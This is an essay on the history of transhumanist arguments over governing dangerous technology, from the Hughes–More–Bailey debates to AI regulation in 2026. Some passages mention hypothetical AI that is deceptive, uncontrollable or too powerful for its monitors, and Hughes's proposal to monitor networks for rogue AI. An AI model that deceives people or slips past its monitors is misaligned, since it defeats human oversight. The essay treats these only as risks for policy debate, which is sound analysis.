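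The example favors Hughes's position in one respect, because it assumes that the rule works. If other countries and terrorists ignore the rule and it removes only a tenth of the danger, then at a probability of 1 in 1,000 it prevents 800,000 expected deaths instead of 8 million, and the delay kills more people than the rule saves. More's symmetrical treatment would also count the chance that the nanomachines might have stopped a natural plague. On the other hand, the example ignores everyone who would never be born after an extinction. Nobody in 2005 could measure the probability of such an accident, which may explain why both men preferred rules that don't depend on it.

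### Bailey on what voters may decide

Bailey worried more about voters than about regulators. In his 2005 review of *Citizen Cyborg* for Reason, he accused Hughes of "fetishizing democratic decision-making". He argued that liberal democracy began by keeping questions about the ultimate meaning of life out of politics. In his view, technologies that deal with birth and death belong in the private sphere, along with sex and reading, where other citizens do not get a vote.

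Bailey also pointed out that the social democracies Hughes admired already banned much of what he wanted. Germany, Austria and Norway prohibited the creation of embryonic stem cell lines, while private research of this kind remained legal in the United States. The United Nations, which Hughes hoped to strengthen, had just passed an ambiguous resolution against human cloning. Elected representatives, not corporations, had ordered the sterilisation of tens of thousands of Americans.

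These bans are awkward for Hughes, who had told libertarians that they needed strong social democratic governments "such as those of Europe". But Bailey exaggerated them by including Britain among the countries that outlawed stem cell research, although his own later paper describes a British agency that regulates the use of embryos in research. Researchers' freedom was not very secure in the United States either. According to the same paper, the House of Representatives had twice passed a bill with ten-year prison sentences for one form of cloning research.

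*Transhumanism and the Limits of Democracy*, the Reason paper that Bailey presented at Arizona State University in 2009, bases the argument on the work of the philosopher John Rawls. Rawls held that reasonable people will always disagree about religion and morality, and that it is therefore unreasonable to use political power to suppress a reasonable "comprehensive doctrine", a worldview that covers life's major questions. Bailey argued that transhumanism is such a doctrine because it addresses those questions coherently, puts some values ahead of others and changes through debate. He concluded that a majority that dislikes enhancement should tolerate it as it would a religion.

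Bailey supported this with the history of American laws on sex and reproduction. Congress banned the mailing of contraceptives and advice about them in 1873. Indiana passed the first eugenics law in 1907, 30 states eventually allowed forced sterilisation, and by the 1960s some 66,000 people had been forcibly sterilised. By the 1920s, 38 states prohibited marriage between black and white people. The Supreme Court later struck down the last of those marriage laws and the bans on contraception. But it had upheld forced sterilisation in 1927, and Bailey acknowledged that it had never comprehensively overturned that ruling. The history is good evidence that majorities can abuse minorities, but it gives less support to the idea that judges will stop them.

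His best modern case is the Whitakers, an English couple whose son Charlie needed a blood transfusion every three weeks. In 2002 they asked the British agency for permission to select an embryo whose tissue would match Charlie's. It refused on ethical grounds, so they went to the United States for the procedure, and their son James was born in 2003. Doctors gave Charlie stem cells from James's umbilical cord, and six years later both boys were reportedly healthy.

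The refusal was a moral judgment unrelated to safety, which is Bailey's point, but an appointed panel made it rather than a majority of voters. Dvorsky, a futurist who summarised the paper for Hughes's institute, noted that by "democracy" Bailey meant any collective or institutional interference with civil liberties.

Bailey complains about fetishizing democracy, but his conclusion is milder. He would let agencies judge safety and efficacy and protect people from force and fraud. Hughes also wanted a drug regulator to test enhancements as it tests ordinary medicines, and courts to overrule voters on basic rights. On enhancement itself, they disagreed more about public funding and whom to trust than about what should be legal.

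### The replies to Bailey

Neither Hughes nor Carrico seems to have answered Bailey directly. In a lecture from the period, Hughes (2006) mentioned Bailey only as an example of transhumanism's association with libertarian politics. Hughes came closest to an answer in a June 2009 interview with Roux about what "democratic transhumanism" meant, when he said that democracy requires "strong guarantees of civil liberties and minority rights" as well as a fairly equal distribution of wealth and power. This addresses the charge that he would let majorities decide everything, but it does not explain why European democracies with such guarantees had banned technologies he wanted to allow.

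The direct replies came from opponents of enhancement. Darnovsky (2009) wrote *Libertarians Diss Democracy* for the Center for Genetics and Society, a group critical of human genetic engineering. She accused Bailey of "disdain for democracy" and grouped him with the investor Peter Thiel, who had written that he no longer believed freedom and democracy were compatible. This was unfair to Bailey, who had argued for constitutional limits on democracy, not for abolishing it.

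Her colleague Reynolds (2009) made a better objection in *Transhumanist libertarian*, writing that Bailey set up a false choice between "data-driven" decisions and ideology. This is a problem for the idea that agencies should decide only questions of safety. A trial can show that a treatment harms one patient in a thousand, but someone still has to judge whether that is too many.

### Forman's and Arrison's reviews

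Forman, an economist at the US Department of Education, thought Hughes wrote too much in *Citizen Cyborg* about the laws he favoured and too little about how a constitution should produce good ones. When Hughes wrote that no society was close to an ideal democracy, Forman took him to mean that incomes were too unequal, which is a complaint about an outcome. Because pressure groups prevent legislatures from simply enacting what the median voter wants, Forman wanted rules about what a legislature may do, with safeguards that everyone could accept in the long run.

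Forman was open to redistribution. If robots or expensive enhancements made many people worse off, he thought a constitution that everyone could agree to might provide for minimum incomes and subsidised cognitive enhancement. He also wanted the American states to decide such questions separately, so that people could move to a state whose laws suited them.

His main criticism was good, and it also applies to Hughes's 2007 proposals, because they would have given censors and police new powers without a court to check them.

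Sonia Arrison of the Pacific Research Institute, a Californian think tank, was less friendly. In TechNewsWorld's *Future Humans*, she wrote that Hughes had wasted half his book on "old socialist ideas" such as redistribution and government-run health care. She also disliked his ranking of living things by self-awareness, which put embryos in the same category of property as toasters. She argued that supporters of enhancement should show how it improves people's lives instead of seeking government endorsement. She admired the biogerontologist Aubrey de Grey, who argued that even religious conservatives have a duty to help cure ageing.

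This alternative to Hughes's strategy might win over people who simply find enhancement strange. It does less for the people Hughes was trying to reassure, who fear that a treatment is dangerous or that only the rich will get it.

### Risk to oneself and risk to others

In January 2002, a member of the Extropians' list argued that a transhumanist who is not a libertarian contradicts himself. The *Transhumanist Declaration* supports a "moral right" to use technology to extend one's abilities. The writer reasoned that anyone who thinks people may do as they like as long as they harm no one else is a libertarian, so non-libertarian transhumanists must want society to limit even harmless enhancements.

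That does not follow, because a social democrat can defend the right to alter one's own body and still tax people to pay for their neighbours' treatment. A libertarian would reject only the tax. But the writer's exception for harm to others matters, because it excludes the technologies that worried Hughes most.

Nearly all of Bailey's examples concern people who choose something for themselves or their families, but nobody chooses to catch an engineered virus from a stranger's laboratory. Rawls does not help Bailey's case either, because a rule against releasing such a virus does not depend on any view of the meaning of life. A government could impose that rule under Bailey's own standard of safety and protection from force.

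More's argument for "learning by acting" has the same limit, because it works only if people survive their mistakes. People also cannot each make their own tradeoff when one laboratory's choice sets the risk for the whole world. Forman's suggestion fails in these cases too, since nobody can escape a pandemic by moving to another state.

Other parts of the case against Hughes apply to technologies that endanger the whole world as well as to those that endanger only their users. Delay still causes deaths, and officials have the same incentives. An agency that governments create to prevent disasters could also start enforcing moral opinions, as the British agency did with the Whitakers. Confining the agency to physical safety by law would help, but Hughes proposed no such limit for his global agencies.

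Reproduction falls between the two kinds of risk, because the child cannot consent. Bailey replied that nobody consents to being born, and that we can presume a child would want better health. He still expected extensive animal testing first, and suggested that genetic enhancement might become acceptable once it was no riskier than in vitro fertilisation.

Private choices can also combine to cause social problems. A review of Bailey's book *Liberation Biology*, quoted in Reason's *Two Cheers for Ronald Bailey's Liberation Biology*, gives the example of parents in China and India who used ultrasound and other techniques to select sons, which led to far more boys than girls being born. Bailey had noted that this problem had not arisen in the United States, but that does not answer the general point.

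Bailey had a stronger reply to people who would regulate every choice with social consequences. He observed that having a child always affects other people, and so does taking a holiday in the Caribbean instead of paying for public parks. Benefits to others can also become a reason for control. Bailey feared that if enhancement made people much more productive, governments might be tempted to impose it on those who did not want it.

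In Amor Mundi's *Technocentrism, Technophilia, and Technophobia* (2005), Carrico argued that technology can be emancipating if democratic processes and accountable authorities ensure that its costs, risks and benefits are fairly shared. By that standard, effects on others include a laboratory accident, but also almost any private choice that leaves other people better or worse off. Regulating all of these would require the kind of authority Bailey wanted to prevent. A narrower test would allow regulation only if a technology threatens physical harm to people who have not accepted the risk. Hughes's controls on pathogens and self-copying machines would pass this test, but most enhancement would be left to individuals, and his national health insurance would need a separate argument.

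## What the dispute meant for views on governing AI

### Yudkowsky's third position

Hughes and More disagreed about how far governments should control dangerous technology. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked at a small research organisation called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, thought the future would depend much more on how programmers designed the first machine more intelligent than people. His reply to Hughes on 6 January 2002 shows how little he identified with either camp.

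Hughes had written that Extropians tended to dismiss catastrophic risks because they believed in the Singularity. Yudkowsky replied that the list's history contradicted this. He thought he could claim to have been the most worried person in an earlier debate there about defences against runaway nanomachines. So a believer in the Singularity could take risk seriously, though Yudkowsky's description of himself is weak evidence about the rest of the list.

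He also denied that the Singularity was an Extropian idea. He wrote that its advocates were "an entirely separate subsector" of transhumanism and included progressives such as the writer Damien Broderick and Ben Goertzel. He answered Hughes's claim that the Singularity required no collective action by asking what he and his colleagues were doing at the institute, "knitting sweaters?"

They were trying to work out how to build a "friendly" AI, one that would want what is good for people. This is a third position because it relies mainly on programmers rather than regulators or markets. A regulator can refuse a licence and a court can make a company pay damages, but neither may have much control over a machine that can outthink everyone. If such a machine is coming, its motives have to be right when it starts, and only its programmers can ensure that. Hughes objected that nobody had chosen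 the programmers.

### Hughes on saviours and experts

In September 2007 Hughes presented his objections at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco. In his talk, transcribed as *Waiting for the Great Leap…Forward?* (Hughes, 2007), he agreed with most of his audience that AI at or above the human level was likely and probably very dangerous. He called friendly AI a good project but doubted that it would work, because a machine could edit its own morals. He also expected machine minds to be very alien. He had kept a gecko for ten years without feeling that they communicated, and he thought a computer would have even less in common with him.

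Hughes wanted to give the vote to machines that could understand and obey the duties of a democratic citizen. Minds would need a licence to use capacities as dangerous as cars or weapons, and the AI equivalents of bombs would stay under accountable democratic control. He cited as a precedent the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, through which 40 countries restrict trade in some cryptographic software, expert systems and supercomputers. This qualifies his claim, in a paper of the same year, that almost no international rules covered such sales.

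Hughes wanted to monitor the world's networks for rogue AI, but he recognized that the monitors would probably need AI too, and that an AI powerful enough to catch a dangerous machine might itself be too powerful to control. He compared the monitors to a soldier trying to control an elephant on a battlefield. He hoped that enhancing human intelligence would let people keep up with AI. Singularitarians, the name believers in the Singularity used for themselves, objected that AI would improve itself far too quickly for that. Hughes answered that people would then have to discuss how to prevent such rapid improvement.

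In *Millennial tendencies in responses to apocalyptic threats* (2008), Hughes placed the Singularitarians in the much older history of millennialism, the expectation that a perfect world will replace this one after its destruction, usually with the help of a redeemer. According to the chapter's abstract, such beliefs can make people overestimate or underestimate catastrophic risks, or become fatalistic about them. Hughes did not use this to dismiss the risks. He had told the Summit that it was reasonable to worry about nuclear war and work for arms control, but magical thinking to expect "three guys in their shorts" in a computer lab to save the world.

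A diagnosis like this can explain why someone finds a forecast attractive, but it can't show that the forecast is wrong. Yudkowsky had made the same point in 2002, when he wrote that an old belief in winged angels had not stopped the Wright brothers from flying.

In *Problems of Transhumanism* (2010), Hughes took up the question of who should decide. He quoted Yudkowsky's claim that it was "vastly easier" to raise a hundred million dollars than to push through global political change. He also attacked Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal for "coherent extrapolated volition", in which an AI would work out what everybody would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. The AI would then guide humanity in that direction. Yudkowsky thought it would be silly to argue with one's own extrapolated wishes. Hughes compared the idea to a Marxist-Leninist party's claim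 to know the true interests of the masses.

The comparison is harsh, but it identifies a real weakness. If a superintelligence misjudged what people wanted, they could not vote it out as they can a government. Michael Anissimov, another defender of the proposal, argued that power corrupts people because of how they evolved and that designers could build an AI without selfish motives. But such an AI could still misjudge what people want. Yudkowsky had a better reply available, that if a superintelligence will end up in charge however people vote, the only choice left is what it values. Democracies would then have to act before anyone built it, which Hughes wanted them to do and Yudkowsky thought would take too long.

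Hughes was gentler with Bostrom, who had argued that preventing extinction might require a "singleton", a single agency with the final say over everything. Bostrom accepted that this could be a democratic world government, which is close to Hughes's own proposal for an armed United Nations with the power to tax.

The essay also quotes More, who wrote in 2004 that democratic arrangements "have no intrinsic value" and matter only so far as they help people achieve shared goals while protecting their freedom. Hughes took this as a hope for a minimal state after democracy, but nothing there concerns the size of the state. The passage fits the 1998 principles, which treated government as a means. Hughes himself ended the essay by looking forward to something better than "imperfect liberal democracy", and he granted that More had never advocated enlightened despotism.

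Two years later, in *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-Millennial Imagination, 1626–2030* (Hughes, 2012), he tried to explain why libertarians and Singularitarians got on so well: people who think technology will advance at the same pace whatever governments do have little reason to bother with public policy. Hughes reported that in 2009 the two groups had campaigned to take over the WTA's board and pushed out the left. By 2012, he wrote, the investor Peter Thiel, whom he described as an anarcho-capitalist, was the main backer of Yudkowsky's institute. Hughes was on the losing side and not a neutral source, but if he was right about the money, the Singularitarians were by then less separate from the libertarians than Yudkowsky had claimed.

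### The pause and after

In March 2023 Elon Musk and others signed an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months, and asking governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. Reason (2023) objected that the letter would require developers to be confident of good effects in advance, which would take "nearly perfect foresight". Yudkowsky thought the letter too weak and wrote in *Time* that "we need to shut it all down".

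This was a big change, because a worldwide shutdown requires the kind of global political agreement that he had once considered much harder to get than research funding. Such a shutdown is also Joy's relinquishment applied to one technology. Advocates of the third position had initially hoped that a few researchers could make government action unnecessary, but the best-known of them was now asking for a stricter ban than Hughes had ever wanted.

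Hughes does not seem to have taken a public position on a pause, but what he has published lately suggests he does not favour one. In its May 2026 newsletter, IEET (2026) recommended an essay in which Holly Buck argues that the left should democratise AI instead of fighting data centre construction. The newsletter also describes a talk in which Hughes called for AI as a public utility and for "universal basic compute", a guaranteed share of computing power for everyone.

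Hughes had set out more of this programme in IEET's *The Technoprogressive Agenda After Fascism*, written after the American election of November 2024. He called the European Union's AI rules "a good start" and wanted experiments with public ownership of the most powerful models. He thought the risks from AI and from nuclear and biological weapons showed the need for stronger transnational institutions. But he also named artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can, among the great projects that government policy could advance, and he complained that excessive regulation had blocked housing and high-speed rail in states run by Democrats.

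Public ownership of AI would address Hughes's old worry about who benefits from technology. It would do less for safety, because a government that owns a powerful model has its own reasons to keep it running, and someone independent would still have to inspect the model.

On 30 May 2026 Hughes argued before an audience in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that AI might end the human race. Long Now Boston's *AI and existential risk* (2026) explains that he and his podcast partner, the philosopher Nir Eisikovits, had swapped their usual roles, so he may not believe everything he said. Still, *Live from Cambridge*, the summary from their podcast Prosthetic Gods, states that he takes catastrophic outcomes seriously even if the machines have no consciousness or real agency. He said that a tool as powerful as a nuclear weapon is dangerous in anyone's hands. In 2007 he had been most concerned about a machine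 becoming self-aware somewhere in the network. A danger that comes from what companies and governments do with AI is much easier to regulate, because regulators know which organizations to oversee.

More gave his view of AI in a 2023 essay, *Existential Risk vs. Existential Opportunity*. David Wood, a futurist who sits on the board of Hughes's institute, criticised it in *The rise of AI* (Wood, 2023), and More replied in the comments on 26 June. He denied wanting the benefits of AI as fast as possible without safety measures, and pointed out that his essay listed measures that would slow development. He wanted to hold the creators and users of AI responsible through existing liability law, product recalls, contracts and insurance. He opposed a central "Department of AI", arguing that agencies follow their own incentives and tend to be captured by the industries they regulate.

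More's example of bad regulation was the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors. Hughes had also used nuclear power as his model, but he thought the international agency was too weak. Neither example settles much about AI, since a national body can be too strict while an international one is too weak. More's reliance on liability and insurance still has the gap that Hughes pointed out two decades earlier.

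More also wrote that the Proactionary Principle "definitely begins with a presumption favoring freedom to innovate", which is franker than his 2005 claim of neutrality. His comment does not mention the pause letter, but someone who starts from that presumption would need strong evidence before supporting a moratorium.

More had borrowed a list of eight conditions for an AI disaster, among them that the AI would have to be uncontrollable, deceptive, self-improving and the only one of its kind. If a disaster requires all eight and each independently has a 50% chance of being true, the chance of disaster is about 0.4%. At 90% each it is 43%, so multiplying the chances doesn't always give a small result. Wood's best criticism was that AI can cause a catastrophe in many different ways, each of which adds to the total risk. If there are ten independent routes with a 2% chance each, the chance that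 at least one leads to catastrophe is about 18%.

More conceded much of this. He wrote that he had been uneasy about multiplying probabilities and that adding them made sense for the full range of AI risks. But he still thought a list of obstacles was mostly appropriate for the specific scenario in which a superintelligence destroys humanity. Even in that scenario, the conditions are not independent, because a machine that deceives people is also harder to control.

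Wood and More were closer on regulation than the exchange suggests. Wood wanted to allow trial and error where failures are local and to be much stricter where they could ruin the whole world. More replied that Wood's practical suggestions, which were mostly for further study, were compatible with his own. They disagreed about whether any real agency would respect the distinction between local and global failures.

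More has since returned to the Singularity in his newsletter, *Extropic Thoughts*, with "Putting Brakes on the Singularity" in June 2025 and "The Non-Singular Singularity" that August. He describes economic, social, organisational and psychological brakes. If they work, there will be more time to learn from mistakes, which strengthens his case for trial and error.

### Who influenced whom

The best-documented link between the transhumanist organisations and present views on AI is Bostrom, the WTA's co-founder. He published a paper on human extinction in 2001, became director of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and started a programme there on global catastrophic risks. The programme led to the 2008 book that included Hughes's chapter on millennialism and one by Yudkowsky on AI. *The Misfit Prodigy* describes how Bostrom, after a tip from the philosopher Julian Savulescu, asked Oxford's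 fundraisers to interest the philanthropist James Martin in his work. According to institute lore, Bostrom won Martin over at a dinner by talking about existential risk and transhumanism, although the details are hazy after twenty years.

*Positive visions for AI*, by Rudolf and Florence, traces the AI safety movement to Yudkowsky and others on a mailing list called SL4. Yudkowsky was also writing to the Extropians' list at the time, and he cited SL4 discussions in his reply to Hughes. The people who did most to shape the field therefore knew the dispute at first hand, but they did not adopt either Hughes's global agencies or More's reliance on markets and liability as their main answer.

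This disappointed at least one transhumanist, the sociologist Fuller, who complained in 2015 on the website of Hughes's institute that Bostrom's approach to superintelligence was "precautionary rather than proactionary". He thought a disaster that killed a large part of humanity was much more likely than one that killed everybody, and that Bostrom neglected the opportunities radical change might open up.

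More's influence on policy writing is easier to see in the vocabulary than in the ideas. Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, is known for defending "permissionless innovation", the freedom to try new technology without asking first. In *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), a post on the Technology Liberation Front blog, he wrote that AI policy has to start from either the precautionary principle or the proactionary principle, More's term. In *On Pausing AI* (2023), on the same blog, he endorsed a Bloomberg editorial that called the pause letter's standard "a formula for outright stagnation". More had been saying similar things since 2004, but so had many other defenders of free markets, and Thierer could have reached this conclusion without him.

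The link to effective accelerationism, a movement that wants AI to advance as fast as possible, is weaker. Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* comes from a writer whose "mind went on fire" when he discovered extropy in the 1990s. This documents one person's path from the older movement to the newer one, but not where the founders of effective accelerationism got their ideas. Their optimism could resemble More's without coming from him. *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations*, a scholarly article on transhumanist visions of the future, ranks Bostrom among the transhumanist thinkers more influential than More.

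### One bundle or several

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres put all these groups under the name TESCREAL, which stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, Singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmists look to a future in space, and rationalism here means the community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing on how to reason well. Effective altruists try to do as much good as possible with limited resources, and longtermists give great weight to people who may live in the far future. Several newspapers and magazines had taken up the word by June 2023, when Torres (2023) published *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*.

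Torres argues that the quarrels within the bundle hide a shared goal. In the Truthdig article *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, Torres writes that accelerationists and effective altruists have almost identical visions of the future and would sit about an inch apart on a five-foot-wide map of ideologies.

Hughes and the researcher Eli Sennesh answered the critics in *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*. They accused them of treating a varied set of philosophies as the project of a network of Silicon Valley elites, and of using loose connections to tie those philosophies to eugenics, racism and right-wing politics. They shared some of the criticisms, especially of the elites, but argued that each philosophy also has a progressive wing, which the critics ignore, and that the left needs its own ideas about future technology. They were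 still making this case in July 2025, on Bungacast's *Are we living in fast times*.

"Conspiracy theory" is too strong, because many of the same people did belong to several of these movements. Some of the better evidence comes from Hughes, who in 2012 described Thiel's funding and the alliance of libertarians and Singularitarians. Torres also has a point about goals, since Hughes, More and Yudkowsky all hoped technology would take people far beyond their present limits.

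But the acronym is a poor guide to what its members want governments to do. Yudkowsky would shut down advanced AI, More would leave it mostly to courts and insurers, and Hughes would put the strongest models under public control. These differences matter to legislators, who have to choose among these policies, though they may not matter to someone who objects to the shared vision.

### Hughes's proposals and the rules of late 2026

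In 2007 Hughes wanted licences for dangerous machine minds, export controls, and international agencies that could inspect and punish. By late 2026 the United States had parts of this, though not in the form he had in mind. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes a June 2026 executive order that called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July.

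Hughes was right that export controls could reach software, but wrong to think that there would be no facility to inspect, because the government knew which company had the models. The arrangement lacks the public accountability he considered essential. In early November, officials would not disclose how it worked, as The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). More's distrust of agencies fits this case well, since a company can hardly plan around rules it cannot read.

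International controls are much weaker. On 9 November six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which promises outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that it sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked governments to agree within a year on a global framework with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). His request comes closest to what Hughes proposed in 2007, but it has not yet produced an agency. The great powers would have to agree to one, and Hughes could not explain how to inspect them.
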